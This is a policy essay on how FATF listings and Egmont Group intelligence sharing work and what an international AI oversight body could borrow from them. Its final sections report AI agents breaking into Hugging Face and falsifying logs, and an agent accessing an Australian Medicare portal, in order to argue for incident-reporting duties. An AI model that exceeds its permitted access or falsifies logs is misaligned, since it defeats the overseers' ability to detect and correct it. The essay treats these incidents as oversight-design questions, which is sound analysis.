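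FATF's *About the Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories NCCT Initiative* describes how groups of reviewers gathered a jurisdiction's laws, compared them with the criteria and sent the jurisdiction a draft report for comment. Face-to-face meetings followed, and then the plenary decided whether to list the jurisdiction. The procedure resembled a mutual evaluation without the two-week country visit. FATF examined 47 jurisdictions in two rounds and listed 23 as non-cooperative.

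Fifteen went on the list in June 2000:

- in the Caribbean and Central America, the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Dominica, Panama, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Vincent and the Grenadines;
- in the Pacific and South-East Asia, the Cook Islands, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Niue and the Philippines;
- in Europe and the Middle East, Israel, Lebanon, Liechtenstein and Russia.

Egypt, Grenada, Guatemala, Hungary, Indonesia, Myanmar, Nigeria and Ukraine followed in 2001.

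Getting off the list was harder than getting on it, because a jurisdiction could be listed largely for gaps in its laws but had to show a working system to be removed. FATF (2001) reported in February 2001, little more than seven months after the first listing, that seven jurisdictions had enacted most or all of the missing legislation. The FATF kept all seven on the list at that point because it wanted to see whether banks were filing reports of suspicious activity, whether supervisors were examining the banks, and whether anybody was investigating launderers. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein and Panama came off in June 2001. Others took years. Six were still listed in mid-2004, when the FATF found that Myanmar had only just issued the detailed rules needed to apply its law. Myanmar was the last to come off, in October 2006.

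The governments of small financial centres objected strongly to all this. A group of mostly rich countries had written the recommendations in 1990 and then the 25 criteria, and was now judging countries that had no vote on either. Those countries could comment on a draft but had no part in the decision on it. It didn't help that Summers (2000), then US Treasury Secretary, welcomed the list on the day it came out and also looked ahead to a list of tax havens. The OECD, which had much the same members, published that second list four days later, and it included several of the same islands.

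The FATF's members could defend judging other jurisdictions as self-protection, because dirty money that enters the financial system through one weak jurisdiction can reach all the others. They had also spent years evaluating, and sometimes embarrassing, one another first. I think these are good reasons for them to scrutinise transactions with a weak jurisdiction, but poorer reasons for letting them alone decide which jurisdictions are weak, since several members had banks that competed with the offshore centres for deposits.

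The objection had most effect at the IMF and the World Bank, where most of the listed jurisdictions were members. The two institutions already reviewed national financial systems and were considering whether to use the FATF's standard in those reviews. Their boards wanted any assessments to be uniform, voluntary and cooperative, and the list did not fit that description well. In late 2002 they started a 12-month pilot with an assessment method agreed with the FATF, which promised not to start a new round of listing reviews during the pilot. In 2004 the IMF and the World Bank made the assessments a regular part of their work. The FATF reviewed no more jurisdictions for the old list after 2001.

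At first, a shared method of assessing all countries replaced the list, but public naming returned quite soon. The FATF set up the International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG) in 2007 to deal with high-risk countries, and after the financial crisis G20 leaders pressed it to name countries publicly. The two current lists date from February 2010. Countries outside the FATF also gained some influence by joining. Russia became a member in 2003, less than a year after leaving the old list, and Israel and Indonesia have joined since.

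### How a country gets on and off the lists today

A country can come up for review because it refuses to take part in a regional body, or because another delegation nominates it over a specific threat. Most often it has done badly in its evaluation. For evaluations under the 2013 methodology, FATF has published what counts as doing badly. Any one of these results is enough:

- a partially compliant or non-compliant rating on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations;
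- such a rating on three or more of six key recommendations, which include the offence of money laundering, the identification of customers and the reporting of suspicions;
- low or moderate effectiveness on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two lows;
- low effectiveness on six or more of the 11.

Turkey had 12 poor technical ratings, well short of the threshold of 20, and only one was among the key six. If its evaluation led to its review, the effectiveness ratings must have been the reason. Turkey would have passed under a system that assessed only statutes, but the FATF put it on the grey list in October 2021.

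A country that does badly in its evaluation first has a one-year observation period in which to fix what it can. If too much remains, the reviewers draft an action plan in consultation with the country, and its government gives a high-level political commitment to finish the plan on time. The country then goes on the grey list, according to a guide to the process by Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025). The remedial plan and the public listing therefore come together, but an AI body could separate these two enforcement steps by agreeing the plan in private and publishing the country's name only if it missed the deadlines.

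The FATF asks other countries to respond differently to its two lists. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the grey-list statement of 19 June, describes countries that are working with the FATF on their deficiencies, and it does not call for enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks on customers and payments. Any costs come from how banks and investors interpret the label. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, the black-list statement, does call for enhanced due diligence and, in the most serious cases, for counter-measures, which can extend to restricting transactions. The FATF "calls on" its members to act and "urges" other countries to do so, because it cannot order either group to act. Myanmar went on this list in 2022, sixteen years after leaving the old one.

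A grey-listed country reports regularly to a regional group of reviewers. Once it has dealt with all or nearly all of its plan, a team visits to check whether the reforms are under way and likely to last. Dawn's *Watchdog acknowledges Islamabad’s completion of both action plans, covering 34 items* reported that Pakistan had substantially completed 34 items in two action plans by June 2022, but that the FATF kept it on the list until a team could visit. Pakistan came off the list that October, and Turkey in June 2024. Monaco's next stage is a similar visit to find out whether its reforms work in day-to-day operations, though News.mc gives no date for it yet. After the visit, the plenary decides on removal by consensus, so a determined minority of members has some room to hold a country back for reasons of their own, although a good report from the visiting team makes this awkward.

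The fifth round of evaluations combines follow-up and listing, which used to run under separate procedures, into a single process, according to FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures*. It also changes the timetable. A country under ICRG review must report one year after the plenary adopts its evaluation. Other countries report after three years, and the next full evaluation comes after six, whereas the previous cycle had lengthened to about ten. FATF's *5th Round Procedures* also has a category of "Key Recommended Actions" for the most important fixes, so that a country with many deficiencies knows where to start.

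In October 2024, 24 years after it began naming countries, the FATF changed how it chooses which countries to review. It now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries (except those with tiny banking sectors), and countries whose financial sectors hold more than $10 billion. It does not review the least developed countries unless its members agree that one poses a significant risk, and that country then gets two years of observation, twice the usual period. The FATF expected the change to roughly halve the number of low-capacity countries under review.

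### Did standards come first?

For its members, the FATF first set rules, then added reviews, then lists. The usual summary of its history follows this sequence but leaves out that the order was different for countries outside the FATF.

| | Members | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|
| Part in writing the 1990 standard | Wrote it | None |
| Evaluation by peers | All by 1995 | Some through regional bodies in the 1990s; a common method with the IMF and World Bank from 2002 |
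| First public warning | Turkey, September 1996 | Seychelles, February 1996 |
| Strongest step by mid-2000 | Threat to suspend Austria | Fifteen jurisdictions listed |
| Lack of a financial intelligence unit | Breach of an explicit recommendation from 2003 | Ground for listing from February 2000 |

Among themselves, the founders roughly followed the conditional version of "build first, enforce later", and penalties began with the points that reviewers could already establish. The FATF treated outsiders more harshly, and many of them faced enforcement before they had gone through an evaluation that they had any share in running. Enforcement was not a complete surprise to them, since the standard had been public for ten years before the list, and more than 130 countries had endorsed the 1996 edition by the early 2000s.

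The FATF also relied for enforcement on its members' power to instruct their own banks, rather than on powers it had slowly built up itself. In July 2000 the finance ministers of the G-7 (2000) announced that they and other FATF members were issuing advisories that called for enhanced scrutiny of transactions involving the 15 listed jurisdictions. A bank that ignored such an advisory would have to explain why at its next inspection. Since much of the world's cross-border money passes through banks in New York, London or Frankfurt, a request from the FATF to the American, British and German governments had a large effect.

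The American powers grew after the list was already in use. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001 in response to the September 11 attacks, let the Treasury designate a foreign country as a "primary money laundering concern" and, at the extreme, make American banks close the accounts that the country's banks used to handle dollars. The Treasury designated Nauru and Ukraine in December 2002 and Myanmar in 2003, in each case after the FATF had called for counter-measures. If the US government had been indifferent to money laundering, the list would have been much weaker. An AI body would need a backer with comparable control over a bottleneck, but the obvious candidates are the countries that dominate advanced chips and models, which are also the ones it would most need to check.

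Financial intelligence units are the clearest test of whether capacity preceded penalties, because they take more building than any other part of the system. Under the 1990 recommendations, banks only had to be permitted or required to report suspicions to the "competent authorities", which could be an ordinary police desk. Reporting became a firm requirement in 1996. By then, several leading members, including the United States, France and Australia, had set up specialised units, and in 1995 the units had formed their own network, the Egmont Group. The recommendations did not explicitly require a country to have a unit until 2003, three years after Criterion 25 had made the lack of one a ground for listing.

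Many of the countries on the list did not have a financial intelligence unit. Russia set up its unit in November 2001, some 16 months after its listing, and the Philippines had no money-laundering law until September 2001. The criterion accepted an "equivalent mechanism", and a missing unit was seldom a country's only fault, so it would be wrong to say that the FATF punished any country purely for lacking one. Having a unit did not keep a country off the list either. The FATF listed Panama, which had created one in 1995, for other failings.

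## Did FATF listings change behaviour, and could similar pressure work on AI?

Governments work hard to stay off the FATF's grey list, even though it does not require banks to stop doing business with listed countries. The usual explanation is market enforcement, in which a listing leads banks and investors to raise a country's costs without any formal sanction. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse gives two conditions for market enforcement: banks must find the assessor credible, and the countries it assesses must be competing for capital.

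Suppose a shopkeeper in Manila is waiting for money from a relative in California. The relative's bank probably has no branch in the Philippines, so it relies on a correspondent relationship, in which one bank handles payments for another. The bank's software scores the payment for risk, partly by country, and a FATF listing raises the score. An employee may ask for more documents, which delays the money. If Philippine business earns too little to justify the extra work, the bank may raise its fees or end the relationship. Philippine banks then press their own government to satisfy the FATF, although, as Morse points out, banks seldom lobby for stricter regulation of themselves.

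The Californian bank takes this trouble because its own regulator can fine it. Morse puts fines for anti-money-laundering failures at close to $2 billion in 2021, and Standard Chartered has paid $1.1 billion for laundering and sanctions breaches. The grey list therefore relies on governments' power over their own banks, as the list of 2000 did.

### What happened to the laws

Morse tested her theory on laws that make it a crime to fund terrorists. Fewer than ten countries had such a law in 2001, and only about 20 had a strong one by 2009. The FATF began its current lists in February 2010, and by about 2015 more than 100 countries had a strong law.

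Morse compared listed countries with the rest because a worldwide rise could have had many causes. In 2009, none of the countries the FATF later listed had a strong law, compared with about 20 percent of those it never listed. Nearly all the listed countries had one within five years of listing, while an unlisted country had only about a 25 percent chance of having one after five years. Morse reports that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt a strong law, and that Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer than some listed countries.

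The FATF listed the countries with the weakest systems, which one would expect to be slow to legislate if left alone, so this selection bias probably works against her finding. A bigger difficulty is that listing comes with an action plan, and a country with no adequate law has to pass one to get off the list. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of listing and the action plan, and cannot isolate how much of it came from banks.

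Other evidence does suggest that pressure from banks led countries to comply. Countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most. Foreign bank lending to the Philippines changed little when the FATF first listed the country, then fell steeply after the FATF threatened it with a higher level of listing. Companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad campaigned for a new law. Turkey's case is less clear because the FATF also threatened to suspend the country's membership.

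Morse (2022), discussing her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, names only four countries that had been on the FATF's list for more than three years as of mid-2020. Sanctions had already largely cut Iran and North Korea off from global finance, so a listing could do little further harm to them. Syria and Yemen had made significant reforms, but the FATF kept them on the list because it could not safely send a team to check. That caution helps to make a delisting credible to banks, but it does some harm to countries whose main remaining problem is a war.

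### How much money moved

The best-known estimate of the financial damage comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, which Kida and Paetzold (2021) wrote for the IMF. They used data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017. Gaps in the data left 81 in their main analysis, and the FATF had grey-listed 28 of those.

Countries often have other troubles when they are listed, and those alone could drive investors away. Kida and Paetzold therefore assembled 2,842 possible control variables, including various combinations of exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates. They used lasso, a statistical method that discards variables which add little to a prediction, to select those that predicted capital inflows and, separately, those that predicted listing. They then ran an ordinary regression with both sets of controls and found that inflows fell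 by 7.6 percent of GDP when a country was grey-listed, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5 percent.

That number is relative to quarterly GDP, so for an economy that produces $100 billion a year, the fall would be about $1.9 billion a quarter. This is still very large, since only about one in four of the emerging and developing economies in their data had a bigger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

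The estimate may be too large. The "grey-listed" period runs from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it, so other events during that time could have affected the result. With one quarter on each side, the estimate drops to 4.8 percent. Grey-listing observations make up only about 0.7 percent of the data, and a separate analysis by Kida and Paetzold shows inflows recovering after the initial plunge.

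A newer estimate is much smaller. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, find that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million for the same $100 billion economy. They estimate only the effect of the formal listing, after allowing for banks that had already adjusted during the evaluation. They also find that only 40 to 70 percent of the loss comes back after delisting, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

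Other results are less favourable to the theory. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) reports mostly harmful associations between 2008 and 2015 but some positive ones later, including with stock market value, possibly because from February 2016 the FATF added only countries that had committed to an action plan, which investors could take as a sign of reform. Morse's own estimate of a fall of around 15 percent in bank inflows relied on only ten listed countries. When other researchers expanded her sample from 656 quarterly observations to 2,680, the estimated fall shrank to less than 3 percent and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no reliable drop in foreign investment or World Bank aid. Banks have many competing lists to consult, and they can buy risk reports on individual clients, which are far more informative than the client's country.

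Governments may be responding partly to an overestimate of what a listing would cost them. A finance minister who expects a listing to cost billions will hurry a bill through parliament even if the true cost would have been small. The FATF can get a new law passed this way, but the same threat would be less effective against a government with enough economists to check the likely cost.

### Laws on paper and laundering in practice

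In its review of about eight years of evaluations, FATF (2022) reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 recommendations into law and regulation, up from 36 percent in 2012. But in practice, 97 percent of 120 countries had low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks and other businesses to prevent laundering. About half had adequate rules for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9 percent were applying them effectively. FATF criticized governments for taking a "tick box" approach.

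The improvement from 36 to 76 percent and the gap between 52 and 9 percent are probably both somewhat smaller than they look. Ratings before 2013 mixed law with practice, so the 36 percent reflects a harder test than the 76 percent. FATF also updated the legal ratings as countries passed new laws, while the effectiveness ratings date from each country's original evaluation. A country rated ineffective in 2015 that improved afterwards would still count as ineffective. I doubt this difference in timing explains much of the gap, though.

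Field experiments measure compliance without using the ratings. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients, in 182 countries. The FATF's standards call for such firms to identify their clients. In nearly half of the replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth they asked for none. Mentioning the international rules in the email did not make firms more careful. Firms in rich countries, including the United States, did worse than those in tax havens.

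That last result suggests that pressure may have changed behaviour as well as law in some places, since several of the havens had been on the FATF's first list. Another possible explanation is that havens had more business to lose from a scandal. The experiment measured whether a firm would begin to deal with an anonymous client. Nobody laundered any money, so the results don't show how much crime better checks would have prevented. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, describes a similar gap between law and practice among banks. Ninety-six percent of countries have adequately criminalised laundering, yet experiments and leaked records show banks failing to screen customers, with wealthy countries again among the worst.

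Ronald Pol, a researcher and one of the policy's harshest critics, estimated in 2020 that authorities seize about $3 billion of some $3 trillion in criminal proceeds each year, or 0.1 percent, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. This is damning if the purpose is to confiscate money. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because a drug dealer who gives up on banks and keeps his cash in a warehouse adds nothing to the amount seized. Nobody has a reliable figure for total proceeds, but FATF agrees with Pol that countries recover only a tiny fraction.

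The evidence on terrorism is mixed. Morse says attacks become fewer and less deadly after a country adopts a comprehensive law against terrorist financing, but she warns that a worried government may be taking many other measures at the same time. In preliminary doctoral research described in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*, seven of eight statistical models showed terrorism still increasing in listed countries three years after listing. Countries with growing terrorist threats may be more likely to be listed, so this does not show that listing failed. The case that listings changed laws is strong, but nobody has established how much crime those laws prevented.

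### Who paid for it

Some of the harm fell on people who had no part in money laundering. According to Morse, several Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each, which leaves local businesses with little choice over fees. For a time, no international bank would serve Nauru or Vanuatu. Bankers call this withdrawal from whole groups of customers "de-risking". Listing was only one cause, alongside the expense of checking customers and the stricter capital rules that followed the financial crisis. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse, 2020) links post-crisis financial regulation more broadly to lower exports from weaker economies and to a shortage of trade finance, the short-term credit that lets an exporter ship goods before the buyer pays.

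Poor states also have to pay for the supervisors, investigators and financial intelligence units that the standard requires, when a small island might reasonably prefer to spend the money on a hospital. Insight Threat Intelligence counted only three places in the Global North on the two lists of June 2025: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. Since 2014 the FATF has urged banks to judge customers case by case instead of dropping whole categories. Its 2024 decision to review fewer low-capacity countries should also reduce the burden. But the FATF does not control the banks, and a bank that left Vanuatu because it earned little there has no obvious reason to return.

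The FATF's rule on non-profit organisations did a different kind of damage. After September 11, the FATF described non-profits as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, and some governments took advantage of this. In December 2020, a year after a critical FATF evaluation, Turkey passed a law on terrorist and weapons financing that let the interior minister suspend association officials facing terrorism charges and expanded inspections of associations. Human rights groups objected that the government was using the FATF as a pretext to control its critics. When the FATF grey-listed Turkey the next year, it urged the government to supervise non-profits according to risk.

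The FATF had already removed the "particularly vulnerable" wording in 2016, a correction that took about 15 years. In 2023 it told countries more plainly to use focused measures that do not unduly disrupt legitimate charities. An AI body that rewarded governments for strict licensing could give similar cover to a government that wanted to silence a critical chatbot or its developers.

### Finding a substitute for the banks

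Several people have suggested copying the FATF for AI, including Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's financial intelligence unit. The first problem is finding somebody to do for AI what banks do for the FATF.

A large bank has millions of customers and cannot investigate each one closely, so the customer's country is a useful shortcut. Frontier AI developers are few enough that a government or large corporate buyer could study every one. Buyers would therefore learn little from a list of deficient countries that they could not find out directly, much as client-level reports have made the FATF's lists less useful to banks. The list would also not distinguish an American company that admitted outside evaluators from one that turned them away. A list of developers, or of particular models, would be more informative.

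Buyers would still need a reason to act on a listing. Banks respond to the FATF because their supervisors punish carelessness, whereas a law firm that buys a model from a listed developer might only face questions from a client. Governments could change this without a treaty, for example by barring listed developers' models from public contracts or requiring hospitals to document why they use one. These measures would work best where a good alternative is available. Because there are only a few leading developers, a listing would also send customers to the listed company's rivals, giving those rivals an interest in how the evaluators scored it.

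A second problem is leverage. A trading economy needs dollar payments every day, and banks can apply pressure in small steps, from requiring an extra form to closing an account. There are three possible substitutes for this leverage in AI.

| Lever | Who could use it | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The United States, with allies that make chips or chipmaking machines | Slow the training of later models | Chips already installed keep working for years |
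| Cloud services | Governments of countries with large cloud companies, mainly the United States and China | Cut off rented computing power quickly | Some cloud companies own or invest in frontier developers |
| Market access | Any government whose customers a developer wants | Stop or restrict sales | Users can copy a model whose weights are public |

Restricting market access comes closest to the FATF's method because many governments could do it, and to varying degrees. Its effect depends on how much of a developer's market takes part. Suppose a developer earns 25 percent of its revenue in countries that act on a listing, and their extra checks drive away a tenth of that business. The listing costs it 2.5 percent of its revenue. If complying would mean delaying a model at a cost of 5 percent, the developer will accept the listing. If its home market, worth another 50 percent, applies the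 same checks, the loss rises to 7.5 percent and complying becomes cheaper. Foreign governments could get the same result without the home market by imposing heavier restrictions, but that would deprive their own companies of the model.

### A moving target

A law against funding terrorists is easy to recognise, and legislators can copy most of it from another country. A good law passed in 2012 will usually still be good in 2017. This durability suited the FATF's listing process, in which Morse could measure progress over five years. According to Insight Threat Intelligence, Tanzania and Croatia each spent two and a half years on the grey list before their removal in 2025. If an AI body kept a developer on its list for that long over a dangerous model, the developer would have replaced the model at least once by the time it was removed.

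The slow recovery after delisting is another reason for care, because correcting a listing based on a false alarm would not fully undo the harm. Customers who had rebuilt their software around a competitor's model might never return, even if the evaluators withdrew the listing a month later.

Listing would therefore work better for lasting obligations, such as having a regulator with the legal right to enter laboratories, than for judgements about what a model can do. The FATF's experience gives much stronger grounds for expecting governments to pass the necessary laws than for expecting their regulators to use them well.

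### Powerful states and states that want data centres

Most of the FATF's successes came against countries that needed foreign banks more than foreign banks needed them. The United States has stayed off the list despite gaps in its rules on trusts and real estate, which leaked financial records have exposed. For the reasons Leicht gives, it would be in an even stronger position over AI, and its companies have a huge home market. A listing might embarrass Washington and cost American companies some foreign sales, but it would be hard to make that harm outweigh the apparent benefits of a lead in AI.

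China also has a large home market, but the United States has restricted its access to advanced chips since 2022. As with Iran, some of the access that a listing could take away is already gone. Chinese developers have responded by using their chips more efficiently and buying domestic ones, and many release their models' weights publicly, which makes a sales ban abroad easier to get around. The United States could offer to relax some chip controls in return for verified safety commitments, but that would be a negotiation between two governments, not market enforcement.

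Morse's two conditions fit better in countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, which compete for foreign investment in data centres and depend on imported chips. Suppose cloud companies and chip exporters trusted an AI body's evaluations and became slower to approve projects in countries with no competent regulator. A government that wanted the investment would have good reason to set up a regulator, and the companies planning to build there would probably lobby for one, as Philippine remittance companies did for a money-laundering law. Evaluators would then have to check whether the new regulator was actually inspecting data centres.

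## How do financial intelligence units share secrets, and could AI evaluators do the same?

An inspector who visits a data centre in Malaysia may learn something that other governments urgently need to know, such as how an AI agent got out of its test environment, but the same details could help an attacker or a competitor. Financial intelligence units have dealt with a similar problem for three decades. They hold bank reports about people who have not been charged with a crime, and a leak can ruin an innocent customer or give a guilty one time to move the money.

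The units exchange this information through the Egmont Group, which has 182 members by its own count. The group began as an informal forum on 9 June 1995, and its members adopted a charter only in 2007, according to the charter's November 2025 revision (Egmont Group, 2025).

To join the Egmont Group, a unit must meet the FATF's definition of a financial intelligence unit, be fully operational, and be willing and legally able to exchange information with every other member. Existing members sponsor the applicant, visit it, and then write a confidential assessment that even the applicant does not see. If the heads of the member units accept the applicant and it commits in writing to the charter, the Egmont Group tells it how to connect to the Egmont Secure Web, the network that carries members' messages.

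A financial intelligence unit that applies to join the network gets no secrets over it until its peers have judged whether it can keep them. National AI evaluators could copy this procedure, although American and Chinese evaluators would struggle to promise to deal with every other member.

The Egmont Group also delays penalties when it changes its rules. Existing members have until 30 November 2028 to meet the provisions added in 2025. Until then, they face no compliance review or sanctions over those provisions, provided they can show that they are working to meet them. Enforcement then begins by default, though a member can ask for more time.

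### A request from Lisbon to Singapore

Suppose a bank in Lisbon reports that a new furniture importer received €900,000 from a company in Singapore and sent all of it to a third country the same afternoon. The Portuguese unit wants to know who controls the Singaporean company, so it writes to Singapore's unit over the Secure Web. It describes the case and the link to Singapore, explains why it needs the information, and names the Portuguese authorities that might receive the answer.

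The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which bind its members, require the request to be specific. The Portuguese unit cannot ask about every furniture company in Singapore, or copy the request to 40 other units in the hope that one of them knows something. In a brochure, the Egmont Group (2025) warns against such "fishing expeditions" and tells units to be willing to offer information in return.

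The unit in Singapore should make the same enquiries it could make in a domestic case, which may include asking the bank for documents. The principles encourage it to send at least a partial or negative answer within 30 business days, which is six weeks, although the money moved in an afternoon. If the Portuguese mark the request as urgent and justify the urgency, Singapore should do its best to answer by the date they ask for, but it has no fixed deadline for a full answer.

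Singapore cannot refuse merely because the case also involves tax, its banks owe their customers secrecy, or one unit belongs to the police and the other to a ministry. It may refuse if the Portuguese unit cannot protect the information or has repeatedly failed to cooperate, or if helping would impede an investigation in Singapore. If it refuses, it has to give its reasons.

Suppose Singapore replies that the owner is a Portuguese customs official. The unit in Lisbon can use this in its own analysis, but Singapore still has a say in who else sees it. If the request named the public prosecutor and Singapore did not object, the unit may assume it can pass the answer to the prosecutor. It must ask again before giving the answer to the tax office, which the request did not mention. Singapore can refuse if, for example, disclosure would damage a criminal investigation or be clearly disproportionate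 to someone's legitimate interests. Even police officers with direct access to the unit's database may see the answer only to the extent Singapore has agreed.

The current wording on consent dates from 2022, when members revised it after a project on obstacles to exchange. The assumption of consent matters because without it a unit could delay a prosecution abroad by not replying. An AI channel would need a similar default, with much shorter deadlines. If an Australian evaluator learned of a weakness from an American one and needed its consent to tell the Melbourne hospital that had to fix it, six weeks would be far too long to wait for a reply.

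But the AI evaluator also needs information to share. The Egmont rules are written for units that can get information from their own banks. If the American evaluator depends on what developers volunteer, it could follow every rule of the network and still be unable to answer the Australians.

### Leaks and suspensions

The Egmont Group cuts off members that mishandle secrets. According to Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine*, it suspended Nigeria's unit in July 2017 for repeatedly failing to keep other units' information confidential and to operate independently of the government, and El Salvador's in October 2018 for a similar lack of independence. Both later returned. The Vatican's unit lost its membership rights in November 2019 over the security of its communications and regained them two months later, after improving its controls. More recently, the heads of the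 units suspended Colombia's access to the Secure Web after an unauthorised disclosure of another member's information, according to the statement in AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group Issues Statement on FIU Colombia*.

Suspension in these cases was partly a penalty and partly a precaution, since other units don't want to keep sending information to one that leaks it. A leak is fairly easy to establish, so an AI network could suspend evaluators that leak from its first year.

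Excluding a member also makes it harder for the remaining members to get information. The Egmont Group expelled Bolivia's unit in December 2008 over weak controls against terrorist financing and readmitted it in July 2013. In between, investigators elsewhere who were following money into Bolivia could not use the Secure Web to ask about it. The group also suspended Russia's unit over the war in Ukraine. A similar political dispute could be more awkward for AI evaluators, because it could remove the country whose models the others most need to ask about.

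### Reporting someone else and reporting yourself

Financial intelligence units have one advantage that AI evaluators would lack, because the information they share seldom embarrasses whoever provides it. A bank that reports a suspicious payment is usually reporting a customer, and when Singapore's unit answers a request from Lisbon, it is describing the owner of a company. An AI developer that reports an escaped agent is reporting its own failure, and a government that passes the report on may give other countries a reason to keep out one of its own companies.

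Aviation offers a closer comparison, because it relies on pilots to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake and told their company, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA has no power over pilots and removes their names before passing on the lessons.

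Denmark went further in 2001 by making reports compulsory as well as confidential. Air traffic controllers who reported within 72 hours were protected from punishment, except after accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. The law also penalised anybody who broke their confidentiality. Reports rose from about 15 in the previous year to more than 900 in the first year. Most of the increase presumably came from incidents that would previously have gone unreported. Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed.

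Relying mainly on punishing banks for failing to report suspicious payments can lead them to report too much. The economist Előd Takáts calls this "crying wolf". In his model, if the fine for missing a launderer is high enough, a bank will report payments it barely suspects, which makes it harder for investigators to pick out the useful reports. American institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. There are far fewer AI developers than banks, but their agents carry out enormous numbers of tasks, and a developer afraid of punishment could easily report every odd action.

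A little algebra helps to compare the two approaches. Let S be the penalty a developer pays for an incident that it reports itself, P the penalty if somebody else discovers the incident, h the extra penalty for having hidden it, and d the chance of discovery. A developer that cares only about its average costs will report when

S < d(P + h).

Suppose outsiders discover one in five hidden incidents, and the penalty is $10 million whether the developer reports an incident or is caught hiding it. The extra penalty for hiding must then exceed $40 million before reporting becomes less expensive on average. If reporting reduces the penalty to $1 million, the developer does better by reporting even with no extra penalty, because hiding the incident costs it $2 million on average. Lenient treatment of honest reports is therefore most useful when outsiders can detect little themselves, as would probably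 be the case in an AI body's first years.

A government can be only so lenient, because few voters would accept a developer avoiding all consequences for a lethal accident by reporting it promptly. The Danish exceptions deal with part of this problem. A regulator can also promise not to use the report itself against the developer while still acting on evidence it finds elsewhere, and it can penalise late reporting without penalising the incident.

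### Four kinds of AI secret

Financial intelligence units mostly send names, accounts and transactions, which are similar in kind. AI evaluators would hold at least four kinds of information that need different protection.

| Information | Who needs it | What a leak could do | A reasonable way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | The affected government first, then developers of similar systems | Expose weaknesses that remain open, and discourage later reports | Full report to the affected government; lessons without names to others |
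| Software vulnerability | Whoever can fix it | Let attackers in before the repair | Details only to the people making the repair, then publication |
| Dangerous-capability result | Regulators and the developer | Show criminals which model to misuse, and how | Broad sharing of the verdict and test conditions; tight control of prompts and answers |
| Model weights | Almost nobody outside the developer | Give a thief a working copy of the model | No transfer; evaluators test on the developer's computers |

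A software vulnerability is normally safe to discuss once users have installed the fix, but this is less true of a method for bypassing an AI model's safeguards. The same method may work on several developers' models, and a developer that has publicly released its model's weights cannot fix the copies that users have already downloaded. An evaluator may therefore have to warn several competitors at once without revealing which company's model it tested.

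Governments are also tempted to keep vulnerabilities for their own spies. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days, and in 2023 researchers writing for the Atlantic Council traced a route from that ministry to the state security service. The Egmont rule that a recipient may use information only for the purpose stated in the request would forbid such use, but American and Chinese evaluators would find it very hard to check whether the other country's intelligence agencies had obeyed.

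Companies already share some of this information with each other under a 2025 agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Governments and outside evaluators have no automatic right to see this information. Developers give evaluators access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Evaluators that hope to be invited back therefore have a reason to stay quiet about what they find.

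### Would a duty to report have helped Australia?

OpenAI reportedly learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had accessed the Medicare statistics portal, and told the Australian government on 10 September, a delay of between 10 and 40 days. If OpenAI had been required to notify the affected government within three days, Australia would have known by 3 September at the latest, and possibly by 4 August.

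An extra week or month would have let officials close the weakness sooner, check whether anybody else had used it, and preserve their own records of the access. Those records matter because the developer's may be unreliable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Medicare agent turned out not to have reached sensitive personal data, so the delay may have done little damage, but Australian officials could not establish that until they knew about the access.

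A duty to answer questions, like the one Egmont Group members have, would not be enough for an AI channel, because a government cannot ask about an intrusion it has not noticed. The Egmont Group encourages its members to volunteer information but does not require it. An AI channel would need a firmer duty to report certain incidents without being asked.

Existing laws would have helped Australia only indirectly. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires the authorities that receive incident reports to notify Australia. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in Europe. The voluntary code that accompanies it suggests deadlines of two to 15 days, with two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California gives developers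 15 days to tell its emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Its definition concentrates on injury, death and catastrophic risk, so an agent that read files in Canberra would probably not qualify.

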